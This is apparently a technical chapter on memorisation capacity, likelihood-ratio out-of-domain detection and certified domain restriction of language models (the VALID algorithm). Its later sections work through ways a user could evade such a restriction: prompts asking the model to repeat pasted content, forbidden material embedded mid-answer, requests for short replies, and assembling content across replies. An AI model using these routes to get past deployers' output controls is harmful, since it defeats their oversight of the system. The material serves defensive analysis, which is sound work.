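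The transformer blocks of the model in the Shakespeare guide have about 786,000 parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, they could store 2.8 million bits, slightly more than the plays contain. The whole model has 33.7 million parameters, which at the same rate could store 121 million bits, or 50 times what the plays contain.

The larger figure is misleading because nearly all those parameters are embeddings of tokens that never occur in the plays, and these can store almost nothing about which word follows which. The embeddings of tokens that do occur can store some information. If the plays used 10,000 different tokens, their embeddings would have 1.28 million parameters, and the estimate would rise from 2.8 million bits to about 7.4 million.

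Morris and colleagues tested a model close to the one in the Shakespeare guide. It also had 4 layers and a width of 128, but its vocabulary of 2,048 brought the total to only 1.06 million parameters. It stored 3.75 million bits, which supports the lower end of the range, but the training was very different. Their runs lasted a million steps with 2,048 sequences per step, so a model would have gone through a dataset of that size hundreds of thousands of times, compared with 300 times in the guide.

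Other measurements give lower rates. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, applied the same approach to small transformers that had to memorise random answers to short sums, and found about 0.785 bits per parameter. The table applies each rate to the guide's blocks alone:

| Measurement | What the models stored | Bits per parameter | Estimate for the guide's blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
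| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 3.6 | 2.8 million bits |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 appearances | Invented facts | 2 | 1.6 million bits |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 appearances | Invented facts | 1 | 0.8 million bits |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 | 0.6 million bits |

Only the highest estimate exceeds the 2.4 million bits in the plays. The four experiments differ in design and length of training, and none used ordinary prose, so choosing a rate is partly a matter of judgement. The guide could probably memorise a substantial part of the plays, but these figures do not show that it could store all of them.

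A model also does not necessarily use all of its capacity to memorise. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 10.77-million-parameter model in *MiniGPT* could store about 39 million bits, 18 times the information in its training text. It trained for 82 passes with dropout, and the difference between its lowest validation loss, 1.478, and its final training loss, 0.6105, gives a rough measure of how much it memorised. That difference is about 1.25 bits per character, or 1.3 million bits over the training text, which is 59% of the text's information.

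Song and Ye offer a possible explanation. They trained transformers of many sizes on division in modular arithmetic, where a model can either memorise the answers or learn the general rule. Some smaller models learned the rule without memorising first, even though their estimated capacity was more than enough to memorise the training examples. Learning the rule was quicker for these models. Larger models memorised faster, and beyond a certain size they did so before learning the rule. If the same holds for prose, a guide's size and length of training both affect how much it memorises, and its capacity sets only the upper limit. The comparison is loose because Shakespeare's text has no exact rule to learn. A researcher with access to the guide can check for memorisation more directly by comparing its loss on passages from the training file with its loss on passages held back.

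## How a single-domain model scores text from other domains

A guide model trained only on Shakespeare's plays can assign a likelihood to a page of tax advice, even though it has never processed anything similar. That likelihood partly reflects whether the page belongs to the target domain, but it also depends on the page's length, how repetitive it is and how well the guide model has learned English. Most of the methods in this section are meant to separate the effect of domain from these other influences.

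### Why every text gets some probability

The last step in a language model turns each token's score s into a probability by dividing exp(s) by the sum of the exponentials over the vocabulary. Because exp(s) is always positive, no token gets a probability of exactly zero. Training lowers the scores of tokens that do not come next, but the gradient on each score is proportional to the token's current probability. In the Shakespeare guide, the gradient that lowers the score of "software" therefore shrinks as the word's probability falls.

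A model also has good reason to avoid near-zero probabilities. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, point out that the loss on a token goes to infinity as its probability approaches zero, so a single unexpected word can be extremely costly. They describe a language model as a mixture:

p(token) = λ × p_true(token) + (1 − λ) × q(token)

where p_true is the real distribution of the next token, q is a nearly uniform distribution over the vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. This is an idealisation, but it captures how models hedge. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models hedge partly because they usually train on each text only once, so they are always predicting something new. A guide that goes through the same plays up to 300 times may hedge less.

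Emde and colleagues kept the full probability distribution when scoring text. Programs that generate text often set the smallest probabilities to zero to avoid nonsense, but in scoring, a single zero would make the product of all the token probabilities zero.

### How fast the likelihood falls

If a model gives the tokens of a text a geometric mean probability of g, the likelihood of N tokens is g^N. This falls exponentially with length for both familiar and unfamiliar text, but faster when g is lower. At 0.05 per token, a text of 10 tokens has a likelihood of about 10⁻¹³, compared with 10⁻²⁰ at 0.01 per token. For 100 tokens, the likelihoods are about 10⁻¹³⁰ and 10⁻²⁰⁰, so the gap grows from 7 orders of magnitude to 70.

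This assumes that g stays about the same throughout the text. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved something close to this for text that a model generates itself. As the text gets longer, the average negative log-probability per token settles near the average entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was at each step. The theorem does not cover text the model did not generate, so the rate for out-of-domain text has to be measured.

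There is reason to expect a single-domain model to predict text from other domains poorly. Hewitt and colleagues generated text with a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four. Once it picked a word that had never followed that context in its training data, the next context was also new, and the output turned into nonsense. A single-domain model has a similar problem when it scores text from another domain, such as a tax form, because nearly every word follows a context unlike anything in its training data.

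Emde and colleagues plotted the log-likelihood of medical answers from PubMedQA and general answers from SQuAD against answer length. The log-likelihood fell roughly linearly with length, so the likelihood fell exponentially, and the gap between the two sets widened as the answers got longer. The gap also widened under Llama, the generalist model in that experiment, so narrow training cannot fully explain this.

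An experiment with novelists gives cleaner evidence because it holds length fixed. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (Stropkay, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a GPT-2 model from scratch for each of eight authors, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. Each model had 8 layers and a width of 128, and was trained on 643,041 tokens of its author's writing. The study then measured every model's loss on books held back from training, in chunks of 1,024 tokens. In all ten repetitions, the model trained on a book's author had the lowest loss on that book, so the lowest loss identified the author every time. Most models' losses reliably separated their author from the others after one or two passes over the training data, but the Twain model needed 77.

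These distinctions are much finer than the one between medicine and tax. But Stropkay and colleagues identified authors by comparing several models on the same book. A deployer with a single guide has to compare different texts under the same model, which is harder.

### Why raw likelihood is a poor test

Accepting every text whose likelihood under the guide is above some cutoff does not reliably select in-domain text, because likelihood falls as a text gets longer. With the probabilities used above, a 10-token text about tax has a likelihood of 10⁻²⁰, while a 20-token text from the target domain has about 10⁻²⁶, so the tax text scores a million times higher. At these probabilities, an in-domain text scores lower than a tax text whenever it is more than about 1.5 times as long.

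In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 20 Newsgroups and used its likelihood to pick out sentences from film reviews. They report the AUROC, the chance that a test ranks a random out-of-domain text as more likely to be out-of-domain than a random in-domain one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Raw likelihood scored 0.008, so it ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. They attribute this to length, since the newsgroup posts were much longer than the review sentences. When the out-of-domain texts were whole film reviews, the AUROC was 0.755.

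Averaging over tokens removes most of the effect of length but not the effect of repetition, which is why strings of repeated place names were at the top of the newsgroup scores. Suppose the guide gives the first six tokens of such a string a probability of 0.001 each and the next 122 tokens 0.9 each. The string's likelihood is about 10⁻²⁴, compared with 10⁻¹⁶⁷ for 128 tokens of ordinary newsgroup text at 0.05 each.

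*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that other language models give a sentence a higher probability each time it recurs, and that the rise is greater for sentences that were fairly likely to begin with. It calls this effect self-reinforcement. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) finds that even a single repeated token can start the process. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters the openings of 16,000 ordinary sentences and always took the most probable next token. The text fell into a loop in 82% of cases. When they instead supplied a phrase that already repeated, the model's uncertainty was high at first but dropped rapidly after the second repetition, and some attention heads specialised in continuing the pattern. This kind of copying requires no knowledge of the subject, which is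 why a single-domain model can give a high likelihood to a string unrelated to its domain.

### When models prefer text or images from outside

Earlier work on image models found a similar problem: they can assign higher likelihood to pictures from another domain than to new pictures from their own. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then scored photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where lower means more likely. Each picture has 3,072 values, so the average difference was about 3,300 bits per picture. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits, which averaged 1.833 bits per dimension, than to new pictures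 of clothing, which averaged 2.958.

Length cannot explain this, because the pictures in each pair were the same size. Stopping training early would not have helped, since the unfamiliar images scored higher throughout training. The effect also appeared in PixelCNN, which predicts an image one value at a time, much as GPT-2 predicts text. But a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images higher likelihood than house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues warned against using likelihood to recognise familiar inputs until researchers understood the behaviour better.

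*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that a model can assign higher likelihoods to outside data than to data like its training data, particularly when the outside data is simpler. Suppose a toy model gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B 0.1 at every position. A 100-token text that it generates will usually contain about ten Bs, and any particular text with exactly ten has a likelihood of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A row of 100 As has a likelihood of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, more than three billion times higher. The model will still produce texts with exactly ten Bs far more often than that row, because there are about 17 trillion such texts.

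*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test based on this idea. It checks whether an input's likelihood is close to what the model usually gives data from its own domain, so an input can fail by scoring too high or too low. The test detected the out-of-domain images in several of the difficult cases. It would probably flag the repeated place names too, but an out-of-domain text with an ordinary likelihood would still pass.

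### Comparing two models

A better approach is to ask how likely the text would be if it came from somewhere else. By Bayes' rule,

P(outside | y) / P(inside | y) = [P(outside) / P(inside)] × [p_out(y) / p_in(y)]

The first factor on the right is how common out-of-domain texts are overall. The second, the likelihood ratio, is the only part that depends on the text y. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test does better than a cutoff on this ratio when both distributions are known. Zhang and colleagues point out that using raw likelihood as the test amounts to assuming that p_out is uniform, as if out-of-domain text consisted of random characters. This is a bad assumption because real off-topic text is mostly good English.

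In practice nobody knows p_out, so researchers have to substitute another model. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) wanted to recognise DNA from unfamiliar bacteria. The likelihoods from their first model gave an AUROC of only 0.626, largely because they depended on the proportion of Gs and Cs in the sequence, which varies widely among bacteria. They proposed training a second, "background" model with the same design on a corrupted copy of the data, typically with 10–20% of the letters replaced at random. This destroys distinctive patterns but leaves the general composition recognisable.

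For models that predict one token at a time, the logarithm of the ratio is a sum:

log [p_in(y) / p_back(y)] = Σ log [p_in(y_n | earlier tokens) / p_back(y_n | earlier tokens)]

When both models give a token the same probability, its term is log 1 = 0, so the token doesn't affect the score. In text, this should happen with many common words such as "the" and "of", leaving the words that distinguish the domain. Ren and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.091 to 0.996 on the task of telling pictures of clothing from handwritten digits.

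Zhang and colleagues used a pre-trained language model as p_out and a copy fine-tuned on the target domain as p_in. This needs no corrupted data, and many deployers already have both models. The table gives AUROC for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2:

| Target domain | Out-of-domain text | Raw likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | Sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
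| 20 Newsgroups | Whole film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests to a digital assistant (SNIPS) | Requests about weather and restaurants | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Requests of 150 kinds (CLINC150) | Similar requests of other kinds | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Ordinary emails (Enron) | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The ratio separates texts from different collections almost perfectly. It does less well on CLINC150, where the texts differ mainly in what the user wants, and it does worse than raw likelihood on text messages. Zhang and colleagues attribute the text message result to spammers misspelling words on purpose to get past filters, which makes their messages unlikely under the pre-trained model as well.

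*Resultant* (2024) gives a general condition that fits this case. The ratio increases the average separation only if the background model gives out-of-domain text a higher log-likelihood, on average, than in-domain text, and nothing guarantees that it will. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that the method only partly solves the problem, because it still requires working out what the background is and training a model of it. The method in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) avoids the second model and, according to Zhang and colleagues, uses data compression for the comparison instead.

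Domain restriction is a favourable setting for the ratio. The text to be judged is a response from the generalist model L, so L can serve as the point of comparison, and its own responses will usually be likely under it. Emde and colleagues put L on top and the guide G underneath, so a high ratio is a sign of out-of-domain text:

log [L(y | x) / G(y)]

where x is the user's prompt. The weak point is an assumption that Ren and colleagues state explicitly: both models should predict the background equally well. They used two models of the same design, and Zhang and colleagues used two versions of the same model. Emde and colleagues compare a model with billions of parameters to a small one trained from scratch, and only the large one has access to the prompt. L will therefore predict many ordinary English words better than G does, even in a perfectly good medical answer. Such words no longer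 cancel out, and they push the ratio up for reasons unrelated to the subject.

The ratio also does not solve the problem of repetition. If both models give each repeated word a probability of about 0.9, the ratio is close to 1, so a harmless repetitive string looks like in-domain text.

### Why the threshold must grow with length

Emde and colleagues illustrate the effect of length with two imaginary texts. L gives every token in both texts a probability of 0.1, while G gives each in-domain token 0.05 and each out-of-domain token 0.01. Each token therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio L/G by 2 in the in-domain text and by 10 in the out-of-domain text. For N tokens, the log-likelihood ratios are N log 2 and N log 10.

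| Tokens | In-domain ratio | Out-of-domain ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 |
| 4 | 16 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,000,000,000 |

No fixed cutoff works for all of these. A cutoff of 500 would accept the two-token text from outside the target domain and reject the ten-token text from within it. A cutoff multiplied by 5 for each token separates the two kinds of text at every length, as would any other factor between 2 and 10. The logarithm of such a cutoff is kN, where N is the number of tokens and k is a constant between log 2 and log 10. Comparing the log-likelihood ratio with kN is equivalent to dividing the ratio by N and comparing the result with k, which is why researchers call this length normalisation. Emde and colleagues accept a response only if it passes this test.

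Real responses from Llama to medical and general questions showed the same pattern. The log-likelihood ratios grew with length, and after normalisation a single threshold could separate the two groups.

Normalising for length corrects the average score, but the scores of short texts still vary more. If the contributions of different tokens were independent, the average over 10 tokens would vary about three times as much as the average over 100. One unusual drug name could then push a short medical answer over the threshold but would have less effect on a long one. Emde and colleagues focused on responses of at least 10 tokens in the medical experiment, mainly because shorter ones are often ambiguous. They also suggest that a more flexible function of length might work better than kN.

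### What the score cannot detect

Even a well-normalised ratio measures only how closely a response resembles the guide's training text, compared with how readily L produces it. Part of that resemblance is style. When Stropkay and colleagues replaced every content word with a placeholder, leaving only function words such as "the", "but" and "which", new models trained on the result still reliably recognised five of the eight authors. Models trained on only the content words recognised six. Style may also explain why the medical guide gave some correct exam answers scores similar to those of off-topic text.

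Meaning affects the score much less. "Take these tablets with food" and "Take these tablets without food" differ by one word, and both words will have appeared in similar places in a medical guide model's training text. If the model gives one word a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.2, the average log probability per token over a 20-token answer changes by only about 0.02 (using natural logarithms). Emde and colleagues acknowledge that a guide model usually cannot distinguish between similar sentences with opposite meanings.

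The score also doesn't measure truth. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) treats a sentence's probability as depending on how likely its message is and whether the sentence expresses it grammatically. A grammatical but false claim can therefore score well if people often make it, while a true statement about a rare disease may score badly. A guide model trained on medical text would probably accept a fluent answer that recommends the wrong dose.

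The guide, G, also has no information about the question because it scores only the response. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax-advice chatbot. "Once a year" is a sensible reply to "How often is a tax report due?" and bad advice in reply to "How often should I shower?", but G gives it the same likelihood in both cases.

The bad answer can even pass more easily than the good one. Suppose G gives "Once a year" a likelihood of 0.0001, while L gives it 0.2 after the question about tax and 0.001 after the one about showering. The ratio is 2,000 for the tax answer and 10 for the shower advice, and a lower ratio passes more easily. However, L would give the shower advice only once in a thousand attempts.

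The evidence is mixed on whether to include the question when scoring an answer. Zhang and colleagues had specialised models answer questions from inside and outside their subjects, then compared four ways of scoring the results. Including the question raised the AUROC from 0.638 to 0.739 for a mathematics model tested against general questions from SQuAD, but lowered it from 0.908 to 0.392 for a legal model. Only scoring the answer alone did better than chance in every comparison. Leaving out the question is also more secure, because the user writes it and could word it to manipulate the guide.

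Emde and colleagues suggest training L to give more explicit answers. For example, "You should shower once a year" contains "shower", a word to which a guide trained on tax advice would assign low probability. This training would help with ordinary users, but someone trying to get around the restriction could ask for short replies.

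## Turning a single-domain model into a limit on a larger one

Tests can show that a length-normalised likelihood ratio separates medical answers from tax advice, but not that it will do so on untested prompts. Emde and colleagues (ICLR 2025) used the same ratio to build a guarantee that holds for every possible prompt, an approach they call domain certification. The mathematics is sound and short, but the guarantee covers less than the name suggests. All logarithms in this section are to base 2.

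### Atomic and domain certificates

Let M be the complete system that a user talks to, and M(y | x) the probability that it returns the text y in reply to the prompt x. An atomic certificate for y is a number ε_y such that

M(y | x) ≤ ε_y for every prompt x

The limit holds for every prompt, including nonsense strings and prompts that an attacker has optimised by computer. If a piece of tax advice has an atomic certificate of 10⁻²⁰, no prompt can make the system return exactly that text with a higher probability.

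Every model has a certificate of 1, because no probability can be higher. Emde and colleagues know of no lower certificate for an ordinary large model. Nobody can search all prompts, and a prompt that asks the model to repeat a sentence may raise the probability of that sentence close to 1.

A domain certificate is the largest atomic certificate over the forbidden set F. If it equals ε, the model assigns no single text in F a probability above ε, whatever the prompt.

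The deployer decides what belongs in F. Emde and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone would try to obtain a text and whether it could do harm. "The sky is blue", repeated three times, is off-topic for a medical chatbot, but nobody would try to extract it, so it can stay out of F. A recipe for tax fraud belongs in F. A love poem is harmless, but many users might ask for one and each takes computing time, so the deployer might include love poems in F.

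Such categories depend on meaning and are hard to turn into an exact rule. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that if a model can produce any string, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. The paper recommends writing rules about meaning as a tolerated error rate for a stated use and adversary. A domain certificate partly fits this description, since ε is the tolerated probability and the adversary may use any prompt, but the certificate doesn't limit how many good answers the system refuses.

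### Why the guide does not receive the prompt

Emde and colleagues start from an imaginary oracle, Ω, that generates texts from the target domain and gives every text in F a probability of zero. Suppose a system satisfied

M(y | x) ≤ 2^k × Ω(y)

for every prompt and every text. It could never return a forbidden text, because the right-hand side would be zero. Texts that Ω often generates would have a much looser limit.

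No such oracle exists, so the guide model G takes its place. G has trained only on the target domain. It usually gives forbidden texts a very small probability, though never zero, so the limit on those texts is usually very small too.

The right-hand side does not contain the prompt x. If it used G(y | x) instead of G(y), an attacker could try to raise the limit by pasting tax advice into the prompt and asking for it to be repeated. This might work because even small models learn to continue repeated text. Without the prompt, G(y) is fixed for each text, so a user can influence which text the generalist model L generates but cannot change G(y) for that text. The drawback is that G(y) does not measure whether an answer suits the question.

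### The copyright method behind it

The idea comes from Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, who wanted to stop models from reproducing copyrighted works in their training data. They compare a model p with a "safe" model that trained without access to the work in question. They call p k-near access-free if, for every work and every output y,

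p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe(y | x)

The safe model could usually reproduce a long work only by chance, which is extremely unlikely. If k is small compared with the length of the work, p is almost as unlikely to reproduce it.

Because training a separate safe model for every work would take far too much compute, Vyas and colleagues split the training data into two halves and train a model on each. If each work appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half is safe for that work. Their CP-k algorithm draws an output y from p and accepts it if log [p(y | x) / q(y | x)] is at most k for both models q. Otherwise it draws again until an output is accepted.

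Vyas and colleagues tried this on an image generator after adding many copies of two pictures to its training data, about 2% of the total. The ordinary model reproduced both pictures. With k = 500, CP-k discarded 3.5% of the model's outputs, and none of 2,000 images from the resulting system was a copy. They estimate that a typical image of this kind has a probability of around 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so even after multiplying by 2⁵⁰⁰, the limit on the probability of an exact copy would still be tiny.

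In this method, the safe model receives the prompt. If a user writes "print the following text" and pastes in a whole book, the safe model will probably print it, so the definition allows p to print it too. Vyas and colleagues find this reasonable and compare it to pasting a text into a word processor. Emde and colleagues removed the prompt from the comparison because allowing this would defeat the purpose of domain restriction, since a user could paste in tax advice.

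### The VALID algorithm

Emde and colleagues call their algorithm VALID, short for Verified Adversarial LLM Output via Iterative Dismissal. The deployer chooses a threshold k and a maximum number of attempts T. For each prompt x:

1. L generates a complete response y of N tokens.
2. The program computes L(y | x) and G(y).
3. If log [L(y | x) / G(y)] is at most kN, the system returns y.
4. Otherwise, the program discards y and returns to step 1. After T rejected responses, the system abstains.

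The threshold is kN instead of k because the log-likelihood ratio tends to grow with length even for good answers.

VALID's guarantee depends partly on its limit of T attempts. CP-k has no such limit and keeps drawing until an output passes. If only a fraction ν of the outputs for a prompt pass, each passing output becomes 1/ν times as likely as it was under the original model, so an attacker could look for prompts with a tiny ν. In VALID, the increase is at most a factor of T for any prompt.

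If half of L's responses to a medical question fail the test and T = 5, the system generates 1.94 responses on average and abstains in about 3% of cases. If every response to an off-topic request fails, it generates and discards five. An operator who restricts a chatbot partly to save money therefore pays the most for the requests it refuses, though this expense ends if users stop making them. The system also cannot show a response word by word as L generates it, because the test applies to the finished text.

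### The bound and its proof

The theorem is that, for every prompt x and every text y of N tokens,

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

To prove it, take any prompt and any text. If the text fails the test, the system never returns it, so M(y | x) = 0 and the inequality holds. If the text passes, rearranging the test gives

L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y)

The system can return y on a given attempt only if L generates y on that attempt, which has a probability of at most L(y | x). There are at most T attempts, so

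M(y | x) ≤ T × L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

The right-hand side does not depend on the prompt, so it is an atomic certificate for y. Its largest value over F is a domain certificate.

The proof assumes nothing about how L or G was trained, but it does require the test to use the same probabilities the program samples from. Many deployers lower the temperature, which makes the most probable tokens even more probable. If the program sampled at a temperature near zero but scored the response with the unadjusted probabilities, it could assign a text a probability of 2⁻²⁰ and still return it almost every time, making the certificate false.

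### A worked example

Let k = 5, N = 20 and T = 1, so that 2^(kN) is 2¹⁰⁰. Suppose G gives the tokens of some tax advice a geometric mean probability of 2⁻¹², and the tokens of a medical answer 2⁻⁴.

| Text | G per token | G for the whole text | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax advice | 2⁻¹² | 2⁻²⁴⁰ | 2⁻¹⁴⁰ |
| Medical answer | 2⁻⁴ | 2⁻⁸⁰ | 2²⁰ |

The limit on the tax advice is about 7 × 10⁻⁴³. The limit on the medical answer is greater than 1, so it restricts nothing, which is what the deployer wants.

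With T = 1, the break-even point is a guide probability of 2⁻⁵, or 1 in 32, per token. Below that, the limit falls as the text gets longer. Forty tokens of similar tax advice would have a limit of 2⁻²⁸⁰. Raising T to 10 multiplies every limit by ten, which hardly matters for numbers this small.

A good answer can also pass when its limit is below 1. If G gave the medical answer a probability of 2⁻⁶ per token, the limit would be 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. But a medical answer can be worded in many ways, so L might generate this exact wording with a probability of only 2⁻³⁰. The answer would then pass because its probability is below that limit.

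### What happens under attack

Suppose an attacker tells L to repeat the tax advice, and L would do so with probability 1/2. The likelihood ratio is then 2⁻¹ / 2⁻²⁴⁰ = 2²³⁹, far above the permitted 2¹⁰⁰, so the system rejects the text. A vaguer prompt might lower L's probability for that text to 2⁻¹⁵⁰. The text would then pass, but the system would return it with only that probability. The attacker's best prompt would bring L's probability to exactly 2⁻¹⁴⁰, which is the certified limit.

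Emde and colleagues point out that this reverses the usual aim of an attack. After a rejection, the attacker has to find a prompt that makes L less likely to produce the desired text. This search is harder than usual, particularly if the attacker cannot see G's scores. But the certificate does not depend on that difficulty, and would hold even if the attacker had copies of both models.

The theorem is only as useful as the guide, G. If a guide gave each of 256,000 tokens the same probability, about 2⁻¹⁸, the theorem would still hold, but every 20-token text would have a limit of roughly 2⁻²⁶⁰, whether it concerned medicine or tax. The deployer could not admit one and exclude the other. A guide that gave high probabilities to some kinds of forbidden text would set the limit for those texts too high, near or above 1.

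### One text or the whole forbidden set

Someone who wants tax advice does not care about the exact wording. The more relevant quantity is the probability that the system returns any text in F, which is the sum of the probabilities of all those texts. For forbidden texts of 20 tokens, adding up the certificates in the worked example gives

total probability ≤ 2¹⁰⁰ × G(F₂₀)

where G(F₂₀) is the probability that G, generating freely, would produce a forbidden text of that length. The result is informative only if G(F₂₀) is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Nobody could confirm that by sampling from G, and a small model that usually writes about medicine may well stray more often. For texts of 100 tokens, the total would have to be below 2⁻⁵⁰⁰.

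A response that mixes subjects shows how much can pass through this gap. Suppose a user asks for 60 tokens of medical advice with 20 tokens of tax advice in the middle. L gives every token a probability of 1/2, and G again gives 2⁻⁴ to each medical token and 2⁻¹² to each tax token. Then:

- L's likelihood for the response is 2⁻⁸⁰.
- G's likelihood is 2⁻²⁴⁰ × 2⁻²⁴⁰ = 2⁻⁴⁸⁰.
- The log-likelihood ratio is 400, exactly the permitted 5 × 80.

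The response passes, although the system would have rejected the tax advice on its own. The certified limit for this exact wording is 2⁻⁸⁰, and the system stays within it. But if L samples from about 2⁸⁰ wordings with similar scores, they all pass. The user then gets tax advice every time, even though every atomic certificate holds. The numbers are invented, and a real G might score the change of subject lower, but the theorem does not rule out this failure.

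Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they certify individual texts and not the whole set. They call the sum intractable because the number of texts in F grows exponentially with length and because F is hard to describe precisely. Vyas and colleagues obtain a limit for whole sets without listing every text, which would indeed be impossible. Their factor 2^k is the same for every output, so they can add up both sides of the inequality and conclude that p produces any set of outputs at most 2^k times as often as the safe model does. (CP-k adds the factor 1/ν.) VALID's factor grows with length, so the same step leaves the enormous multiplier calculated above.

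A constant threshold would avoid that multiplier, but it would reject many good answers because they are long. The length-dependent threshold makes VALID usable for long answers but gives a much weaker guarantee about F as a whole.

A domain certificate's guarantee also covers only one response at a time, so it does not limit what a user can assemble from many separate replies. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the copyright method. It proves that a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying, and notes that the definition offers no guarantee against many prompts.

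### What a finite sample can establish

Finding even the largest atomic certificate over F is infeasible, because it would mean checking every forbidden text. Emde and colleagues use a finite sample of out-of-domain texts instead. They argue that a worst case is easier to estimate from a sample than a sum over F is, and that testing on a finite dataset is standard practice in machine learning.

The deployer can start from a desired ε and work backwards. For each text in the sample, the largest threshold that keeps its limit at or below ε is

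k = (log ε − log T − log G(y)) / N

and the deployer uses the smallest of these values. Take ε = 2⁻³⁰, about 10⁻⁹, with T = 1:

| Sample text | G per token | Largest permitted k |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 2⁻¹² | 10.5 |
| 10 tokens | 2⁻⁸ | 5 |
| 3 tokens | 2⁻⁶ | −4 |

The deployer could use k = 5 without the three-token text but has to lower it to −4 to include that text. The system would then return a response only if its per-token likelihood was at least 16 times lower under L than under G, and almost no good answer would pass. A single short text can make a useful domain certificate impossible, which is a practical reason for leaving very short responses out of the analysis. Emde and colleagues expect modern models to write longer answers, though a user can always ask for a short one.

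The maximum over a sample can be lower than the maximum over F but never higher. If a deployer sets k from 1,000 texts drawn at random from some source, the chance that another text from the same source exceeds ε is about 1 in 1,001. This is useful for similar texts, but it is not a limit on the worst text in F, and an attacker has no reason to choose texts from the deployer's source.

These points affect an example from Emde and colleagues, in which a system handles 10 requests a second and its deployer can tolerate one response from the out-of-domain sample per year. They recommend a domain certificate of about 10⁻⁹. Ten requests a second make about 315 million a year, so a text with that limit would appear at most about 0.3 times a year on average, even if every request were an attack aimed at producing it.

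That arithmetic works for one text. If the sample contained 10,000 texts, each with a limit of 10⁻⁹, the certificate would allow up to 3,150 such responses a year. Guaranteeing no more than one a year on average would require an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹³. The deployer could get a tighter limit by adding up the atomic certificates for the sample, since most will be far below the largest. But the total would still cover only the exact texts in the sample, so it would not cover a piece of tax advice from the sample with one word changed.

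The weaker statement still rules out reliable extraction of a particular known text, such as a fixed set of instructions that an attacker wants the system to repeat. It also lets the deployer compare thresholds and guide models. It does not support a claim that the system will go off-topic only once a year.

### Other routes to a guarantee

Other certification methods from 2025 and 2026 often limit the overall risk of bad output, but they need different assumptions or cover fewer prompts.

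*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) also builds on the copyright work. It combines several models and assumes that s of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm draws a response from a randomly chosen model and computes the likelihood of that response under every model. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest likelihoods divided by the average of all the likelihoods. After R rejections, it abstains. For every prompt and every set of unsafe responses, the probability that the algorithm returns an unsafe response is at most R times the average probability for the s safest models. If those models produce an average of one unsafe response in a million and R is 10, the combined system produces at most one in 100,000.

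A deployer could apply this algorithm to just L and G, with s = 1. The probability of returning anything in F would then be at most R × G(F), without the factor 2^(kN). But the algorithm would accept a 20-token answer that is twice as likely per token under L as under G only about once in 500,000 attempts, so the system would nearly always abstain. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs models whose outputs overlap. They also warn that some jailbreaks work on many models at once. A guide without access to the prompt does not have this weakness. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by identifying models that seem unsafe for a task and excluding them.

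Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, study the total probability of a harmful response to one fixed prompt. If none of n sampled responses is harmful, a standard 99% confidence interval has an upper limit of about 5.3/n. Lowering that limit to 10⁻⁹ would therefore take more than 5 billion harmless responses to a single prompt. They also search the tree of possible continuations for harmful ones and add up their probabilities. Given the classifier of harm, this sum is a certain lower limit on the total probability, but it cannot show that a model is safe.

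*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses a guardrail model that receives both the prompt and the response. This model checks the response claim by claim, and the system regenerates any claim the guardrail flags. The method uses a calibration sample to calculate an upper limit on risk at a chosen confidence level. Access to the prompt should help the guardrail recognise an answer that does not suit the question, which G cannot do. But the guardrail also supplies the risk scores, and the limit relies on the assumption that later prompts resemble the calibration sample.

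*SCOPE* (2026) applies similar calibration to the boundary of the subject a service covers. It accumulates evidence from a stream of off-topic examples and certifies a detector only if the detector rejects them often enough. Some detectors that ranked examples fairly well were still only partially certified.

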